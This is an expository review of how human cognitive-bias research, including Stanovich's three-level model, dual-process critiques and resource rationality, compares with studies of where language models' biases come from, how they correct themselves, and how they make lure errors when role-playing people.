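Three of the same researchers returned to this question with a better design in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025). They used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B (2024) and T5-11B (2020), each with its own published instruction data. OLMo's data, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between a user and an assistant, while T5's, Flan, combines more than a thousand language tasks. The researchers trained a version of each model on each dataset, a method they call cross-tuning. If bias comes mainly from instruction data, models tuned on the same data should have similar biases, whereas if it comes mainly from pretraining, the similarity should be between models with the same base.

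They trained twelve models by repeating each of the four combinations with three random seeds, numbers that fix chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. To save computing, they adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. On a general test of knowledge, the models trained on their own data improved at least 85 percent as much as the original tuned versions.

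The team measured 32 biases, including anchoring, framing, loss aversion and stereotyping. Most problems described a manager's decision in two versions that differed only in the feature meant to trigger the bias. In the anchoring test, for example, one version first asked whether the manager intended to allocate more than 74 percent of a budget.

Chance alone changed some scores considerably. Three copies of OLMo-7B that differed only in random seed scored −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10 on negativity bias, the tendency to give more weight to bad information than to good. One training run is therefore weak evidence about any single bias. Averages over the three seeds were more stable. Their correlation with the original tuned model's scores was .49 for OLMo and .59 for T5.

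Exchanging the data had less effect than the choice of base model. This is easy to see in two biases, because tuning had originally pushed OLMo and T5 in opposite directions on them. The table gives averages over the three seeds.

| Base model | Instruction data | Belief bias, valid arguments | Certainty effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Tulu-2 (its own) | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| OLMo-7B | Flan (exchanged) | −0.23 | −0.07 |
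| T5-11B | Flan (its own) | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| T5-11B | Tulu-2 (exchanged) | 0.08 | 0.07 |

On belief bias, every average kept the direction of its base model. But the effect in T5 was much weaker than the original Flan-T5's 0.50, so the cheaper training did not fully reproduce the original bias.

To compare all 32 biases at once, the researchers treated each model's scores as a list of coordinates and measured the distances between models. They then asked whether the models formed tighter groups by base model or by instruction data. One of their measures, the silhouette score, compares a model's average distance to the others in its own group, *a*, with its average distance to the other group, *b*:

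silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

A score of 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and 0 means the groups overlap completely. Grouping by base model gave an average of 0.104, grouping by instruction data gave 0.028, and random grouping gave 0.014. Only grouping by base model beat chance in a test that shuffled the labels. When the researchers used the scores for thousands of separate scenarios instead of one score per bias, both groupings beat chance, but grouping by base model again scored higher, at 0.066 against 0.034.

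The same pattern appeared in six models that other groups had built from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, both from 2023. Grouping these six by base model gave 0.096, and grouping them by instruction data gave 0.014. This is useful support because those groups had trained the whole model, not just a few added parameters.

The evidence favors pretraining, but scores around 0.1 mean the groups overlap heavily. Much of the variation between models came from neither the base model nor the instruction data. The main experiment also used only two base models, which differ in both design and pretraining text, so its results can't separate the effect of design from the effect of pretraining text.

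### How tuning can reveal a bias

The biases were much stronger after instruction tuning, which may seem odd if biases come mostly from pretraining. A study of a different bias, *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), offers an explanation. It tested six families of open models, most from 2024, to examine how models abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example with "I think the answer is B".

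The researchers looked for the attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another, that led models to follow wrong hints. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, resetting eight heads to their state without the hint reversed 69 to 92 percent of the switches to a wrong answer. Resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8 percent. Putting the pretrained model's settings for such heads into a tuned model hardly changed how often it followed hints, so tuning probably hadn't created the tendency in those heads.

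The results depended heavily on the question format. Tuned models normally receive questions in a chat format that marks the user's and the assistant's turns. Most of the pretrained models rarely answered correctly in this format, which left few correct answers for a hint to overturn. In plain text, which both kinds of model can handle, the pretrained models often followed hints. On questions that both the pretrained and tuned versions could answer, tuning significantly reduced hint-following in four of the six families and increased it in OLMo-2.

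Tuning can also bring out the tendency without teaching it. Gupta and colleagues trained the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a misleading hint. In chat format, it followed hints at least as often as a model tuned on 939,000 examples. But later training also strengthened the existing tendency, with the final reinforcement learning stage increasing the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons.

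Studies disagree on whether pretrained models have this tendency. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that pretrained models almost never followed such hints, while their tuned versions did. The format of the questions may explain some of the disagreement. Following a hint is a different error from the certainty effect or belief bias, so Gupta's explanation may not apply to those. But his explanation does show that a bias that increases after tuning could still have originated in pretraining.

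Pretraining and post-training can also influence each other. According to the same study of alignment tuning, the developers of Qwen2.5 (2024) used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter their pretraining data and to write some of it. Pretraining can also affect post-training, because developers often build the reward model, which scores answers during post-training, from a pretrained model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Gemma differed from those built on Llama in which value-related words they scored highly, even after training on more than 630,000 human preferences.

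Examining the inside of a trained model has not yet shown where its biases come from. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for internal patterns associated with bias in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, both from 2024. Subtracting these patterns while the models ran reduced biased answers by 26 to 32 percent, but subtracting random patterns reduced them almost as much. Even a pattern specific to one bias would not show whether the model had copied that bias from people or developed it for another reason.

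The cross-tuning result has a similar limit. It traces much of the bias to the pretrained model, but that model's behavior depends on both the human text it learned from and the constraints of its design. An error copied from the text would remain after researchers swapped the instruction data, and so would an error caused by limited computation. To tell these causes apart, researchers could pretrain the same design on different bodies of text and then tune every version in the same way. Itzhak and colleagues considered a version of this experiment but rejected it as too expensive.

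## The three-level model of the mind and its counterpart in language models

An error that a language model has copied from its training text reaches the user only if nothing corrects it first. Psychologists' accounts of how people correct their errors can help us work out what correction would involve in a language model. Stanovich's three-level model describes this process in people step by step, with separate roles for intelligence and thinking dispositions.

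The model extends dual-process theory, a family of theories that divide thinking into automatic and deliberate processes. Daniel Kahneman made the names System 1 and System 2 famous in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Stanovich divides System 2 in two, which gives three levels:

- The autonomous mind consists of processes that start whenever their trigger appears, such as recognising a face or recalling a well-practised sum.
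- The algorithmic mind is a person's computing capacity, including the capacity to hold information in mind and to suppress a response.
- The reflective mind consists of a person's goals and thinking dispositions, which determine when the person uses that capacity.

Intelligence tests measure the algorithmic mind, while rational thinking also depends on the reflective mind. *Intelligence and Rationality* (2019), a chapter by Stanovich, Toplak and West, uses this difference to explain why intelligence and rational thinking correlate less than perfectly.

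### How people correct a first answer

A reflection test that the psychologists Keela Thomson and Daniel Oppenheimer published in 2016 asks how many cubic feet of dirt there are in a hole 3 feet deep, 3 feet wide and 3 feet long. Many people answer 27, although a hole contains no dirt. In Stanovich's model, a person who corrects that answer goes through these steps:

1. An automatic response arises. The three measurements trigger multiplication, and 27 comes to mind.
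2. The reflective mind detects a need to interrupt. The person notices that the question is odd, or has a habit of rereading before answering.
3. The algorithmic mind suppresses the response, so the person does not say 27.
4. The algorithmic mind sustains a simulation. The person pictures the hole after someone has dug it and finds it empty.
5. The person answers zero.

During the simulation, the person has to keep the imagined situation apart from their representation of the real world. Stanovich calls this decoupling, an idea he took from Alan Leslie's work on pretend play. A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone needs a copy of the idea of a banana that can change while the original stays the same. Without that separation, the child might believe that real bananas are telephones, a confusion Leslie named representational abuse. Adults need the same separation to imagine an action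 without treating it as done, or to follow an argument from premises they think are false. Belief bias occurs when the separation fails and a person's beliefs about real diamonds affect their judgment of an argument's logic.

Decoupling takes a lot of mental capacity. In his Beautiful Minds interview, Stanovich suggests that it evolved to be demanding so that people would not lose touch with the world for long, though he offers no test of this. He also conjectures that tests of fluid intelligence mainly measure how well a person can sustain a decoupled simulation. If he is right, intelligence matters most in steps 3 and 4, and dispositions in step 2.

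Errors can arise at several points in this process:

- A person with a mindware gap has nothing that conflicts with the automatic response, so there is nothing to detect.
- A person may know the rule but fail to notice that it applies.
- A person may notice the conflict but be unable to suppress the first response or keep the simulation going. Stanovich calls this override failure.
- A person may think hard about the first picture of the problem that comes to mind and never simulate an alternative, which Stanovich calls serial associative cognition. In the card problem, someone can reason carefully about the A and the 4 without ever considering the 7.

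High intelligence should therefore help most when something signals that the first answer needs correcting. Students who see only one version of a problem have little reason to doubt their first answer, which fits the finding that intelligence is only weakly linked to framing effects among them. However, student samples make this a loose test of the model.

### Criticism of the two systems

Dual-process theorists of the 1990s often published tables of paired features, in which System 1 was fast, unconscious, effortless and associative, and System 2 was slow, conscious, effortful and rule-based. David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in 2018 that mental processes do not fit neatly into these two groups. A skilled typist, for example, types quickly and with little awareness of individual keys, but does so intentionally and can stop at will. If speed, awareness, intention and control vary independently,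 there is little reason to sort every process into one of two types.

Wim De Neys raised a different difficulty by asking people to answer reasoning problems twice. They had to give the first answer within seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, which left little capacity for deliberation. They then had unlimited time for the second. Most people whose second answer was correct had already given it the first time. De Neys also found that people who gave the tempting wrong answer were often less confident than they were on a similar problem without a trap, so they had apparently sensed a conflict without resolving it.

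Both results are hard to reconcile with a theory in which intuition produces errors and deliberation corrects them. The theory also has a logical problem, because if people need to deliberate to notice a conflict, something else must already have started the deliberation. De Neys proposes that people have several intuitions at once, and start to deliberate when they are uncertain because two of these intuitions are about equally strong.

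In reply to the complaint about features, Stanovich said that he and others had compiled the tables to summarise a scattered literature, not to claim that the features always occur together. In Beautiful Minds, he says that only two features define the types. Type 1 processes are autonomous, meaning that they run when triggered, without input from higher-level control. Type 2 processes carry out decoupling. Speed and effort usually go along with these features but do not define the types.

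He also accepts De Neys's evidence and credits him with a research program on the subject. With enough practice, a rule becomes automatic and can often override a wrong intuition immediately. Someone can therefore reach the correct answer quickly, or take longer and still be wrong.

This answers Melnikoff and Bargh well, but it makes the theory harder to test, because researchers can time a response far more easily than they can establish whether a person kept a simulation separate from their beliefs. De Neys's evidence also limits how often the five steps occur, since they apply only to people whose automatic response is wrong and who have no equally strong correct one. Those people may be a minority of those who solve a given puzzle.

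### Is written reasoning System 2?

Many AI researchers describe a direct answer from a language model as System 1 and written reasoning as System 2. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, classifies models that answer at once as fast thinking and step-by-step methods as slow thinking. It also uses the terms differently, calling the neural network itself System 1 and the search and calculation tools attached to it System 2.

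*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) divides the two systems differently. It classifies language models in general as System 2, because an answer of *T* tokens requires *T* runs of the network, and reserves System 1 for models that reach a decision in a single run. A chatbot's one-sentence reply is therefore System 2 under this scheme but System 1 under the previous one. The guide describes its terms as an analogy about the amount and form of computation and does not claim that networks work like human minds.

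The difference between the two ways of answering is easier to see in symbols. Let *p* be the function that the trained network computes. A direct answer is a draw from

p(answer | question)

With written reasoning, the model draws a series of steps and then an answer:

p(step 1 | question)

p(step 2 | question, step 1)

p(answer | question, step 1, step 2, ...)

The function *p* is the same in every line, and only its input text changes. Each run of the network is autonomous by Stanovich's definition, since it starts whenever text arrives and proceeds the same way whether or not the problem needs thought. The same kind of run produces both reasoning tokens and the tokens of a hasty reply.

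Some critics conclude that models have no System 2. *CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) argues that a model that writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought (CoT), may imitate the format of deliberate reasoning without performing operations such as checking for logical consistency. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) accepts that written steps help, because they keep intermediate results where the model can use them. But it argues that people want a System 2 to check each step exactly, and that more text from the same generator can't do this.

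These are good reasons not to treat a long written solution as evidence of checking. But the use of one network for both kinds of text doesn't show that models lack a counterpart to deliberation, since the human brain also produces both intuitions and deliberation, using many of the same regions. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* itself raises the possibility, following the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, that human reasoning is also intuitive inference, applied to reasons. A better way to compare models with people is to ask whether anything in a model detects a conflict, starts an override, and keeps a supposition apart from a belief.

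### Looking for the three functions in a model

A model's token probabilities could be used to detect conflict between answers. Suppose that, after the bat-and-ball problem, a model gives a probability of .50 to the tempting answer and .40 to the correct one. Two such likely answers would resemble the competing intuitions that De Neys thinks prompt people to deliberate. But these probabilities are hard to measure because the correct answer could begin with "5 cents", "five cents" or "$0.05", so its total probability is a sum over every wording. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* notes that this sum takes a lot of computation and is often impractical. It adds that training adjusts these probabilities to predict language, not to report confidence, and that confidence stated in words is also unreliable.

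Such a signal could exist without the model using it. The program that runs the model picks one token and continues. Later runs can still use the network's internal states from earlier positions, so some trace of the competition may survive. But no separate component is dedicated to detecting it and stopping the answer.

Training partly determines when a language model starts an override. When developers reward solutions that end correctly, they can make a phrase such as "let me check" more probable at points where checking has led to correct answers before. This works somewhat like a disposition, although the tendency is stored in the same parameters as everything else the model has learned. A user can also start an override by asking for a second look, and a developer can do so by turning on a reasoning mode, whereas in Stanovich's account of human thinking, the thinker decides whether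 to think further.

People and language models also differ in how they can suppress a response. A person can hold back an answer before saying it. Once a standard language model has written "10 cents" in its reasoning, it can contradict the phrase but not delete it, and every later token can draw on it. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, discuss a related weakness that Luo and colleagues reported that year. Reasoning models that began with a poor approach seldom recovered, which reduced accuracy by roughly 20 percent. People have a similar difficulty. Meyer and Frederick's participants, for example, defended prices they had worked out themselves. The models' weakness also resembles serial associative cognition, in which a person thinks at length but never leaves the starting point.

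Decoupling has a closer counterpart in some respects. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while it answers, so a supposition in one conversation can't corrupt its stored knowledge as pretending might corrupt a child's. Within the conversation, suppositions are less separate from assertions because both are part of one sequence of text. Stored knowledge can also interfere with reasoning from a supposition. The tuned models from 2022 and 2023 that showed belief bias judged an argument partly by what they had learned about the world.

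Stanovich attributes the difficulty of decoupling to the pull of the real world, which people must resist while they imagine something else. This explanation does not apply to language models, which need about as much computation for a token about an imaginary hole as for one about a real hole. If models fail to keep suppositions separate from facts, the cause is more likely what they learned than the effort of pretending.

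### Lure errors when models play people

Role-play is a demanding kind of supposition, because a model playing a careless person has to give answers it could correct. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues, 2026) used role-play to test whether models could stand in for human participants in research, and it produced surprising evidence about the System 1 analogy. The study gave models invented personas, each with a stated personality and a level of cognitive reflection from 0 to 4, and compared the models' answers with those of 473 adults in Britain and the United States.

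The test included Thomson and Oppenheimer's four problems and four newly assembled ones. The researchers counted lure errors, the specific wrong answers that such problems tend to prompt, such as 27 cubic feet of dirt. To compare settings, they gave each model the same 150 personas, 30 at each reflection level, which produced 1,200 answers per setting. The table shows the four models, all from 2026, that they ran both with and without the separate reasoning stage.

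| Model | Lure errors with thinking on | Lure errors with thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 12.7% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Turning thinking off removed most of the lure errors in Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a direct answer were like a person's unchecked first response, lure errors should have become more common. The drop makes sense if these models needed the reasoning stage to work out what an unreflective person would say. The errors would then come from imitating such a person and would be weak evidence of how the models solve problems for themselves.

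Several other results support this reading. In full runs with 471 personas, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash made far fewer lure errors when the persona had a higher reflection level. Across personas, scores on the two sets of problems correlated at .88 to .97, compared with .36 in people, as if each model had treated the stated level as a general instruction to answer well or badly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran without extended thinking, answered every problem correctly in its four full runs. In a separate check with 100 personas at the two lowest levels, it made lure errors in 10.2 percent of answers, but only after the prompt explained that giving plausible wrong answers was the correct way to play the role.

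However, the imitation does not always require reasoning. Gemini 3.5 Flash made lure errors in 21.3 percent of answers with thinking at its minimal setting. Claude Fable 5 made them in 36.2 percent of answers at its default settings, the highest rate in the comparison. Weatherhead and colleagues suggest that post-training may explain some of the differences between models, but they did not test any cause.

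A language model can match people's overall error rate and still reason differently from them. In its full run, Claude Sonnet 5 made lure errors in 33.3 percent of its answers to Thomson and Oppenheimer's problems, the same as people's rate after the researchers adjusted for those who had seen the problems before. But about half of the model's personas solved all four problems, and only 20 percent solved two or three, compared with 73 percent of people.

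Earlier language models made such errors even without being asked to play a role. In a 2023 study described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski tested ten generations of OpenAI models and likened their quick answers to System 1. According to the study's title, human-like intuitive errors emerged in large language models and then disappeared in ChatGPT. GPT-5.6 Sol continues that pattern. It made one lure error in 2,400 answers, even though many of its personas were supposed to be unreflective.

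A direct answer can therefore be correct, as De Neys found in people. The models may have practised such problems so much in training that the right answer is the most probable from the start, which would correspond to Stanovich's automatic rules. They may also have memorised some solutions, since Thomson and Oppenheimer's problems are public and versions of the newer ones may circulate online. A model can also still work through a few steps in its visible answer when its reasoning stage is turned off.

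### Do models lack metacognition?

Stanovich's reflective mind overlaps with what other psychologists call metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. In Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens's account, monitoring carries information from a mental process up to a supervising level, and control carries decisions back down. Noticing that 27 seems wrong is monitoring, and stopping to think again is control.

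In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) argue that current AI falls short in metacognition more than in raw ability. In a 2025 revision of the preprint, they point out that models often invent an answer when they could admit ignorance. They also cite evidence that models misjudge their own goals, their abilities and the strength of their evidence. On this view, a model resembles a person with a powerful algorithmic mind and a weak reflective one, and making it more capable would not by itself solve the problem.

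In the journal version, Johnson and colleagues make the narrower claim that the weak point is perspectival metacognition, the ability to manage several points of view on a problem that has no single correct answer. One of their examples is a leading cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because the colleague knows the patient's history better. They distinguish this ability from checking one's reasoning on a well-defined task, which is what the hole problem requires. Their argument may therefore be right about medical advice or family disputes without explaining errors on heuristics-and-biases tasks.

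They also list evidence that models available by early 2026 have some metacognition. Models can monitor and control part of their own internal activity when researchers give them feedback about it. Models can also sort math problems by the method needed to solve them and, on easier problems, judge whether a step went in the right direction. Some can decide when to stop searching for a solution.

The strength of this evidence depends on how a model uses the information. Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, define metacognition by its function, so a model could have it without being conscious. They count monitoring as metacognitive only if the result is available to guide a later evaluation or action. A confidence score that a researcher extracts and the model never uses would not qualify.

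In self-consistency, a common technique, the user has a model solve a problem several times and takes the most frequent answer. Suppose that six of ten attempts at the bat-and-ball problem give 10 cents and four give 5 cents. A simple vote returns 10 cents, which is wrong, and ignores the disagreement, which is a useful warning. A system with better control would treat the split as a reason to check both prices against the question.

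The evidence that models can correct themselves without outside help is still weak. Ji and colleagues describe self-correction as fragile and often dependent on prompts or external checking programs. Oh and Gobet criticize systems that generate an answer and then verify it, because these systems start writing before they have assessed how hard the problem is or which method suits it. People often make this assessment first. Oh and Gobet propose adding a monitoring stage before the first attempt, but they have not tested whether it improves accuracy.

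Some errors do appear to come from a failure to use knowledge that the model already has. Johnson and colleagues report that asking a model "Could you be wrong?" leads it to bring up information about possible errors and biases in its answer, even though the question supplies no new facts about the problem. The hint about 10 cents helped some people with the bat-and-ball problem in the same way.

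A person still has to ask the question, so the technique shows that a model can respond to a warning but not that it can produce one. Researchers could test whether it can by altering the model's internal signals of uncertainty without changing the question. If the model then checked its answers more or less often, it would have a counterpart to Stanovich's second step.

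## Why people think less than they could

Many people who could notice and correct a wrong first answer do not. Psychologists call them cognitive misers.

### How people save effort

*Overcoming Miserly Processing* (Stanovich, 2020) separates three forms of miserliness. People may accept the automatic answer without deliberating, deliberate about only one version of the problem, or start to override the automatic answer but not finish. Many automatic answers come from answering an easier question than the one in the problem.

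People who say that the ball costs 10 cents usually accept the automatic answer. Framing effects can arise in the same way. In one problem, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. Program A would save 200 of them for certain, while Program B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose A. A second group chooses between Program C, under which 400 people will die, and Program D, which has a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. Most of this group choose D, although C is the same as A and D is the same as B. In Big Questions Online's *How Can Science Help Us Make Better Choices?*, Stanovich explains that people accept a problem as given and do not try describing it another way. They could find the other description by subtracting 400 from 600.

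Kahneman and Frederick used the term "attribute substitution" for answering an easier question in place of a hard one. In the stereotype problem about engineers and lawyers, the probability that the person is an engineer depends on both the description and the proportion of engineers in the group. Judging how much the person resembles a typical engineer is easier, and people who answer that question instead ignore the proportion of engineers.

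The substitution is often only partial. Ferreira, Assunção and Seruti (2023), in *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias*, asked 80 students in Lisbon what percentage of engineers and of lawyers would fit each description. They then chose group sizes that gave the problem a definite answer. For a student who said 90 percent of engineers and 30 percent of lawyers, for example, they could describe a group of 10 engineers and 90 lawyers:

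engineers who fit = 10 × .90 = 9

lawyers who fit = 90 × .30 = 27

probability of an engineer = 9 / (9 + 27) = .25

The median answer was exactly right when the correct answer was 25 or 50 percent, but it was only 60 percent when the correct answer was 75. Individual answers missed by an average of 20 percentage points, and the students tended to give the group sizes too little weight. Still, they did use the sizes, which they would not have done if they had judged by resemblance alone. The procedure made this easier than usual by reminding them of their own estimates just before they answered.

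Ferreira and colleagues also review explanations other than saving effort. People may not take into account that the experimenter picked the person at random, and they neglect group sizes much less when they see the draw or make it themselves. They may also assume that an experimenter who supplies a description wants them to use it. In one study, people relied on the description more when it came from a psychologist than when it came from a computer.

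A clearer case of miserliness is a problem by the computer scientist Hector Levesque, which Stanovich discusses in Scientific American. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? More than 80 percent of people say that they cannot tell, because the problem does not say whether Anne is married. But there are only two possibilities:

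- If Anne is married, she is a married person looking at George, who is unmarried.
- If Anne is unmarried, Jack is a married person looking at her.

The answer is yes whether or not Anne is married. Most people can work this out when they are told to consider every possibility, or when "cannot be determined" is not among the options, so they have the ability but do not use it unprompted. Someone can also think about the problem for a while and still get it wrong, by continuing to reason from the missing fact about Anne without considering each case in turn.

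Failed override is harder to observe. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould wrote that he knew Linda was less likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, but a voice in his head kept insisting that she could not be just a bank teller. Giving in to that voice would be a failed override. Stanovich thinks most people who get the Linda problem wrong feel no such conflict and accept the automatic answer. He also counts many failures of willpower as failed overrides, since a person can recognize a temptation, resist it for a time and still give in.

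The same wrong answer can come from any of these failures, or from not knowing the rule needed for an override. Stanovich warns that no single task measures only one of them.

### What makes thinking costly

Evans and Stanovich (2013) argue that deliberate reasoning places a heavy load on working memory, which holds only a little information at a time. Someone keeping both possibilities about Anne in mind will find it hard to follow a conversation at the same time. Automatic processes interfere much less with other thinking.

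In an experiment published in 2006, De Neys tested whether override needs this capacity. People judged whether arguments were valid while a second task took up some of their working memory. The second task made them worse at arguments where belief and logic conflicted, such as the earlier one about transparent diamonds, but not at arguments where the two agreed. People with a larger working memory did better on the conflicting arguments, but the second task affected them in much the same way as it affected everyone else.

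These results suggest that people need spare capacity to override a belief. But they do not show that every correct answer requires an override, since most people whose final answer was correct in De Neys's two-answer experiments had also given the correct answer first.

Deliberation also takes time, and circumstances can change before a person has finished. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) therefore treats speed as part of good thinking. But people can also take too long to decide. In one kind of perceptual experiment, people judge whether more dots are moving left or right and earn points for correct answers. Waiting for more evidence prevents mistakes but leaves time for fewer rounds. Lieder and Griffiths cite a 2014 analysis by Holmes and Cohen, who found that people would earn points faster if they waited less.

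Concentration can also feel unpleasant. Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed in 2013 that this feeling is a rough signal of opportunity cost, the value of whatever else the mind could be doing. On this view, an equation feels more tedious with a phone within reach because working on it means giving up something more attractive.

### Paying people to think harder

If people make errors because thinking is not worth the trouble, a large enough payment for correct answers should remove many of the errors. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 1,236 college students in Nairobi. They studied four sources of error:

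- neglecting base rates, such as the number of engineers in a group
- anchoring
- failing to think through what would follow in each possible case
- relying on intuition in the Cognitive Reflection Test

The researchers used three levels of payment: none, a standard laboratory payment, and one 100 times as large. The largest, worth more than a month's income, raised response times by 40 percent, so the students apparently tried harder. But their performance improved only very slightly or not at all, and large biases remained in every task.

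Response time is a rough measure of effort because it does not show what people do with the extra time. Some students may have gone over their first answer without looking for another, much as Meyer and Frederick's participants defended prices they had worked out themselves. Others may not have known the rule they needed. In either case, lack of motivation is unlikely to be the main reason for their errors.

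Payment seems to work better on some repeated choices. Suppose that exactly one of two buttons pays in each round, the left button 70 percent of the time and the right button 30 percent. Someone who always presses left wins 70 percent of the rounds. Many people instead press each button about as often as it pays, a pattern called probability matching, and they win less often:

.70 × .70 + .30 × .30 = .58

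Lieder and Griffiths cite studies in which people moved from matching toward always choosing the better option as the payments increased. These results may differ from those in Nairobi because people doing such a task see after each round whether they have won, so they can learn more by paying more attention. Someone who answers "10 cents" moves on to the next question without finding out that the answer is wrong.

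### The best use of limited resources

Herbert Simon argued in 1955 that theories of rational choice should replace the all-knowing "economic man" with an agent whose behavior fits the information and computing capacity people actually have (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bounded Rationality*). Such accounts are called theories of bounded rationality.

Simon's best-known example is satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. Suppose someone wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from. If every outcome of the second gamble pays between $5.50 and $9.75, a satisficer takes it without looking at the remaining five. One of those might have been better, but the satisficer saves the effort of examining them.

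Simon's principle does not settle which shortcut a person should use. Lieder (2020) answers that people reason rationally when their strategies make the best possible use of their limited time and mental resources. This is resource rationality, and it adapts an idea from AI research called bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program would perform better on the same hardware. Lieder and Griffiths apply the idea to a single judgment or decision with a formula, which in simplified form is:

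best strategy = the *h* that maximises E[u(result) | h] − E[cost | h]

Here *h* is any strategy the person's brain can carry out, and *u* is the value of the result. E is the expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The cost depends on how long the strategy takes, how much mental capacity it uses, and how valuable that capacity would be elsewhere.

Suppose that a quick answer is right 70 percent of the time and costs nothing, while deliberation is right 95 percent of the time and costs 2 units. Let *V* be the value of a correct answer, with a wrong answer worth zero:

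value of answering quickly = 0.70V

value of deliberating = 0.95V − 2

Deliberation is better when 0.95V − 2 > 0.70V

0.25V > 2

V > 8

Suppose a quick answer is right 70% of the time, and deliberating raises this to 95% but takes time worth 2 units. If a correct answer is worth 4 units, answering quickly yields 2.8 on average and deliberating yields 1.8. If it is worth 20, answering quickly yields 14 and deliberating yields 17. A busier person might lose 5 units by deliberating, and would then do better to deliberate only if a correct answer were worth more than 20.

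The threshold also depends on how much deliberation improves accuracy. If deliberation takes effort worth 2 units but raises accuracy only from 70 to 72 percent because the person lacks the right rule, it is worthwhile only when a correct answer is worth more than 100 units. Thinking harder may therefore not be worth the effort for someone who does not know how to solve the problem. This could explain some of the errors in Nairobi, though the students who took extra time must have expected it to help.

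The same reasoning can explain anchoring. Suppose people estimate a number by starting from an anchor and adjusting. The anchor is 16 units from the correct answer, and each adjustment halves the remaining error. Removing one unit of error is worth 1 point, and the time each adjustment takes is worth 3 points. The first adjustment removes 8 units of error and the second removes 4, so both are worthwhile. The third would remove only 2, which is worth less than the time it takes. It is therefore best to stop after two adjustments, which leaves the estimate 4 units too close to the anchor. These numbers are only an illustration, but Lieder and Griffiths report that many actual anchoring effects are consistent with this kind of tradeoff between speed and accuracy.

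People do not need to solve the formula before every decision, which would itself take a lot of thought. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that evolution and learning have already solved most of the problem and left people with habits that take little effort to use. Oh and Gobet describe an earlier model by Lieder and Griffiths, in which a person learns from experience which way of thinking suits which type of problem. This learning is imperfect, so the person would still sometimes use the wrong strategy.

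In planning experiments, people came fairly close to the standard, achieving about 86 percent of the best possible balance between decision quality and time spent. They made the same planning moves as the ideal strategy only about 55 percent of the time, so they must often have used different moves that worked almost as well.

More impressively, the theory predicted a behavior that nobody had designed it to explain. In one task, people chose among bets whose payoffs were hidden until they clicked on them. A computer search for the best strategy produced a shortcut that researchers had not described before. The shortcut is to check only what each bet pays in the most probable outcome and take the first bet that pays enough. A later experiment confirmed that people use it in the kind of problem for which it is best.

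The main weakness of the approach is that researchers can rarely directly measure how much time and effort thinking takes. They often estimate this from the behavior they are trying to explain, and if they could assume any amount, they could make almost any error look like the best use of limited resources. In a commentary printed with Lieder and Griffiths's article, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs complain that the theory does not restrict what counts as a limit. Time may be the limit in one model, and memory or attention in another. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge the danger and say that researchers should measure limits independently where possible, or test each model on behavior it was not built to fit.

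### Is saving effort irrational?

Lieder and Griffiths propose that psychologists reserve the term "cognitive bias" for departures from the best use of limited resources, instead of applying it to any departure from logic or probability. The correct answer to the bat-and-ball problem would still be 5 cents, but a person who said 10 cents might have reasoned well enough if the answer did not matter.

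The psychologist Shira Elqayam questions the usual advice to think harder, because that advice assumes that logic or probability theory always gives the correct answer, that people are capable of reaching it, and that they fail because they stop too early. Critics have challenged each of these assumptions. In the Nairobi experiment, paying people to continue longer hardly helped, which is evidence against the third.

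Stanovich agrees that quick processes often give a good first approximation, but he objects that people also save effort when a mistake would be serious. In Scientific American he blames shallow processing for poor medical treatment, the misuse of evidence in court and costly financial misjudgments. In Big Questions Online he asks readers whether they spend proportionately more time choosing a job or a mortgage than choosing a film or a pair of shoes.

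Someone who gave a mortgage no more thought than a pair of shoes would usually fail the resource-rational test too, because a higher *V* justifies more deliberation. So the two sides disagree less about what people should do than about how often they do it. Stanovich's examples do not settle this, because they describe bad outcomes but not how much anyone thought or whether more thought would have helped. A doctor who misreads a test result may have thought hard but not known how to account for how rare the disease is.

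The Nairobi experiment does measure effort at high stakes, but its results don't clearly support either side. The students worked harder when the stakes were higher. But if they could have found the right answers with a little more work, a month's income should have been reason enough to do it. Defenders of resource rationality have to assume that most of the students could not have found the right answers, or that habits formed in ordinary life do not adjust quickly to an unusual test.

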